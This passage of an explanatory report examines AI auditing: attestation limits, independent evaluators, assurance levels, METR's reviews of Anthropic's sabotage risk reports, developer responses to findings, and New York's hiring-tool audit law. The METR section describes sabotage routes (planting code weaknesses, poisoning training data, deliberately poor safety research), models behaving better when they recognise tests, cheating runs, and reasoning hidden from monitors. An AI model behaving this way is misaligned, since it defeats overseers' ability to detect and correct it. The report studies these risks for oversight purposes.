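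In the refusal example, a sceptical customer might have asked before the audit how the developer counted refusals. Once the 98% result carries a hardware signature, the same customer may assume that an expert has already checked this. A developer could even choose an easy test to get an impressive certificate.

Bicakci offers the best reply by making a narrower claim for attestation. Bicakci argues that it certifies that the stated model processed the stated input under the stated rules and that nobody altered the output. It does not certify that the model made a good decision, and someone else has to check whether the rules were fair. Scaramuzza and colleagues similarly say that proofs move trust elsewhere instead of removing it. Verification still helps on this narrower claim, because developers who can't invent a score have one fewer way to mislead, and critics can concentrate on whether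 the test was any good.

The work of Luck and colleagues supports both sides. It confirms that a valid proof can be deeply misleading if it relies on a hidden assumption, in this case that good results on the audit examples would carry over to new ones. But they also found the assumption, stated it precisely and designed a procedure that doesn't depend on it, which suggests that researchers can repair at least some of the fallacies.

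The reply works only if the people who rely on a certificate understand how little it covers. Some public officials who received vendors' FactSheets lacked the expertise to interpret ordinary technical answers, so they would probably struggle with a list of hashes. For them, the registry entry should state in plain words which test the developer ran, who chose it, and that the signature does not show whether the test was good.

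## Independent evaluators and levels of assurance

A signed certificate can show that a 98% refusal rate came from a particular model and test, but a person still has to judge whether the test was good. The developer's staff know the system best but have the most to lose from a bad result. An outside reviewer has less to lose and may ask questions that nobody inside has asked. How much to trust the reviewer's conclusion depends on the terms of the review.

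### What a good outside review requires

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, says in its overview *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, says more cautiously that outside assessments may help to confirm a company's safety claims and add independent methods "in appropriate contexts".

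In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). An embedded evaluator works inside the company it evaluates, much as an employee would. The signatories ask for evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the company, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. They also want evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report.

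The signatories want evaluators to see what senior employees doing the same kind of risk assessment would see, and to talk to staff one to one. Outsiders have usually had far less access. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that independent evaluators mostly tested models through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, after the developer had added its safeguards. Such tests show how the product behaves but give little idea of what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards.

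Evaluators need enough time and expertise to make use of their access. A reviewer can read a risk report in a day, but repeating the experiments behind it could take months. Few organisations have experts in biological weapons, network security and model training, so the letter asks companies to give several evaluators access and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control, except that the company could temporarily redact text to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.

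Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain business if companies followed the letter's requests. But two of the five conditions, on independence and transparency, would also bind the evaluators.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

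| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company chooses to provide | How a particular system behaves | The best of current practice, and the suggested baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
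| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions | A firmer conclusion about the whole company, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check whether the company is deceiving the auditor | That no significant deception took place | Not yet feasible |

If a developer reports a 98% refusal rate, an AAL-1 auditor might test the version the developer supplies and accept its word that customers use the same one. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read deployment records and ask staff who can overrule the safety team. An AAL-3 auditor would check those records against other evidence, and an AAL-4 auditor could rule out a second, hidden set of records. Ruling that out probably requires technical tools, such as attestation, that don't yet work on the largest models.

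The levels grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whether or not it is favourable, so a company could undergo an AAL-2 audit and fail it. A level also doesn't guarantee that the tests were well chosen, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics instead of only checking the company's. They also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings stop being valid, because a new release can make the findings misleading within days.

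Brundage runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, and several of his co-authors work for evaluators, including METR. They propose a market in which their own organisations would compete.

### METR's review of a sabotage risk report

The non-profit METR wrote the most detailed outside review that is publicly available. It reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered eight routes to harm, such as planting weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of future models, or deliberately doing safety research badly. It did not cover other dangers, including people misusing the model.

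METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's evidence and reasoning support its conclusion. On 11 February, Anthropic sent a small METR team the full draft, including five passages it planned to withhold from the public. It also shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent its first review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR had updated its review by 4 March.

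By then the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks, so the review came too late to inform the release decision. METR acknowledges that those weeks of use without a major incident made it more confident.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. Of the 15 claims it rated, METR agreed with ten and mostly agreed with four. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR found significant problems in the reasoning behind seven of the claims, but none serious enough to overturn the main conclusion.

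METR had two major objections. Many of Anthropic's tests used artificial scenarios, and the model may have recognised them as tests and behaved better as a result. METR also knew of bad behaviour that these tests had missed. In its own measurements, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it used different software and checks for the two models.

The other objection concerned the evidence about what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three called this likely and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, so the final count was zero. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR points out that the follow-up could have put pressure on them.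 METR recommends proper tests of the upper limit of the model's abilities.

Through its access, METR learned something that no disclosure audit could have found. Anthropic told METR privately that its own experiments on whether the model could carry out a side task unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

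An earlier review had led Anthropic to change one of its factual claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of the text that monitors read.

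In the same review, METR had to take a lot on trust. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, to check for misrepresentation, but interviewed only one before publishing. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model. Both reviews fit the description of AAL-1 fairly well, though they covered some company practices as well as the models.

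### Who controls what the public learns

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of Opus 4.6 but did not. The only redaction was to one minor point, which METR reworded to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious, and readers cannot tell whether that happened here.

The final review also omits some of the original report's weaknesses. METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review after Anthropic revised the report. In the February version, METR had also rated the reasoning behind an additional claim as significantly flawed. METR (2026) published both versions and recommends the February one, which assesses the report as METR first received it.

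The terms have continued to change. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had more direct access and editorial independence than in its earlier work. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used an older arrangement because METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new terms. In November, METR had much deeper access, described in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

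| METR's review of Anthropic | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Full report, internal documents, written answers, one employee interview | Reviewed the text before publication and changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Veto and redactions; METR reworded one minor point |
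| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto and redactions; neither used |
| AI research assessment, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Redactions, which removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the last of these, METR could share its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that might help competitors, which is a legitimate reason. Deeper access improved the review but made it harder for anyone else to check, because the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

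METR still contradicted Anthropic in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

### Whether developers act on the findings

An accurate evaluation changes nothing if the developer ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Casper, Singh and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, is the largest study of how developers respond to evaluations. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

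The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of the 211 findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of the 179, they searched for a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. They found none for 154 (86%).

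Public policy responded to 40 of the 211 findings, or 19%, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the warnings. A company would count as giving no response if it fixed the problem quietly, fixed it publicly without crediting the evaluator, or already had a fix under way and never mentioned it. Anthropic's revisions after METR's questions would probably not count as a response either, because they changed an argument in a report, not the model or its safeguards.

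Companies documented responses to 25 of the 179 findings. They may have acted on others without documenting it, but to have acted on a majority, they must have done so for at least 65 of the other 154. Nobody outside the companies can confirm whether they did, which is why Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the repairs. Casper had argued for stronger oversight before the study appeared, as a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and a signatory of the open letter.

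### Auditing the system around the model

Most of these reviews cover a model, or one company's use of it, rather than the whole product that customers see. The shop's refund assistant, for example, can give wrong answers even if the model and the search tool each work properly on their own, because the search tool may pass on an old policy without its date.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) looks for research on audits that examine such connections. It compares the problem with the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had integrated new control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. Aircraft makers have long had separate audits for faults that appear only when parts work together.

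The researchers gathered 4,259 documents, mostly from six academic databases, and kept 58. Of these, 65.5% proposed or described an auditing method rather than applying an existing one. Healthcare was the most common subject, at 34.5%. General-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems together made up only 29.3%, although companies now build many products on them.

Davis and colleagues sort the audits by whether they examine connections between components, between a system and its surroundings, or between several systems. For the refund assistant, an auditor would check in turn what the search tool passes to the model, how staff and customers react to the assistant's answers, and what happens when the assistant sends an instruction to the shop's payment system.

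The share of audits that look at whole systems cannot be calculated by dividing 58 by 4,259 (1.4%), because the 4,259 documents included 1,443 duplicates and many others that were not about audits of AI systems. The searches also ended in November 2024, before much of the work on AI agents, and would have missed audits that companies kept private. The review is better evidence that published methods remain largely untested than of how often auditors examine whole systems. Davis and colleagues also cite Rismani and colleagues, who found that over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

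### New York City's compulsory audit

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit centres on the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

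impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool selects 120 of 600 men (20%) and 60 of 400 women (15%). The ratio for women is 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the overall median. They calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

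US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

The ratio is also not very informative when samples are small. If the tool selected 12 of 60 men and six of 40 women, the ratio would again be 0.75, but selecting two more women would raise it to 1. The ratio measures one kind of unequal outcome and leaves out age and disability. It also cannot show whether the tool identifies good employees. A tool that picked candidates at random would be useless for hiring, but it would tend to score close to 1 in a large sample.

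For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others could have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell which explanation applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

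The city also detected little non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in the law's first two years. When it reviewed 32 companies, it identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases.

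Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law. A candidate who never receives the notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected the application, so employers that ignore the law are the least likely to attract complaints. The law requires the auditor to be independent, but employers decide for themselves whether they need one and have little reason to expect an inspection.

### Objections to relying on outside auditors

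Local Law 144 also allows employers or their software suppliers to choose and pay the auditor, as companies do for financial audits. An auditor who wants more work then has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and developers, and require auditors to disclose financial ties. They also call for making auditors' pay less dependent on the company. METR states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it model access and usage credits. Even an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company to invite it back.

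Some critics are more concerned about the evaluators' politics than their finances. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on catastrophic AI risk. Reviewers who share the same beliefs may ask a narrower range of questions, even if nobody pays them. Using several evaluators with different views, as the letter demands, is a better remedy than searching for a single neutral one.

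Developers reasonably worry about leaks, since a reviewer with deep access may learn training methods that would be valuable to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with accountants, possible buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their networks. A reviewer can work on the company's premises, or let only some of the review team see the most sensitive material. Such limits leave fewer colleagues able to check the reviewer's judgement.

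Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for frontier developers, but the shop with the refund assistant doesn't need embedded researchers. It could pay someone to re-mark 100 of its 400 answers and write some new questions. EY found that assurance reviews usually turned up problems, which suggests that a review may be worth the money even for ordinary companies. For the largest developers, Brundage and colleagues propose combining occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring, so that auditors don't have to repeat everything after each update.

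The hardest objection to answer is that auditors may come to approve companies without scrutinising them. An auditor can follow every step and issue a clean report without asking whether the steps were the right ones, and the company can then use the report to deflect criticism. Brundage and colleagues share this fear and propose an independent body to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Inspection would help most if the body sometimes repeated an audit, as New York's Comptroller did with the city's 32 companies.

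Publishing disagreements also helps readers assess a review. METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in both sabotage reviews, which alone could mean that the risk was low or that METR was too accommodating. METR also listed the arguments it found weak, so readers can judge for themselves.

### What the law requires

Few laws require frontier developers to have an independent audit, but the Center for Democracy and Technology describes a growing number of proposals from US states, Congress, the executive branch and industry. It also warns that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still notoriously difficult. Lawmakers could therefore require assessments before there is agreement on how to do them well.

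Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that three major federal proposals were before Congress in early December 2026 and that none had become law. All three would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. California's SB-53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

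Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but does not require an outside evaluator. The voluntary Code of Practice asks for independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when a provider cannot find a qualified one. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European AI Office has since organised a workshop on embedded evaluations of these models, although the law does not yet require them.

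Companies have moved faster than lawmakers on access. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that supervises US stockbrokers. Stockbrokers have to belong to that body and can lose their right to trade if they break its rules. For now, however, an AI developer that disliked its evaluator's findings could end the arrangement.
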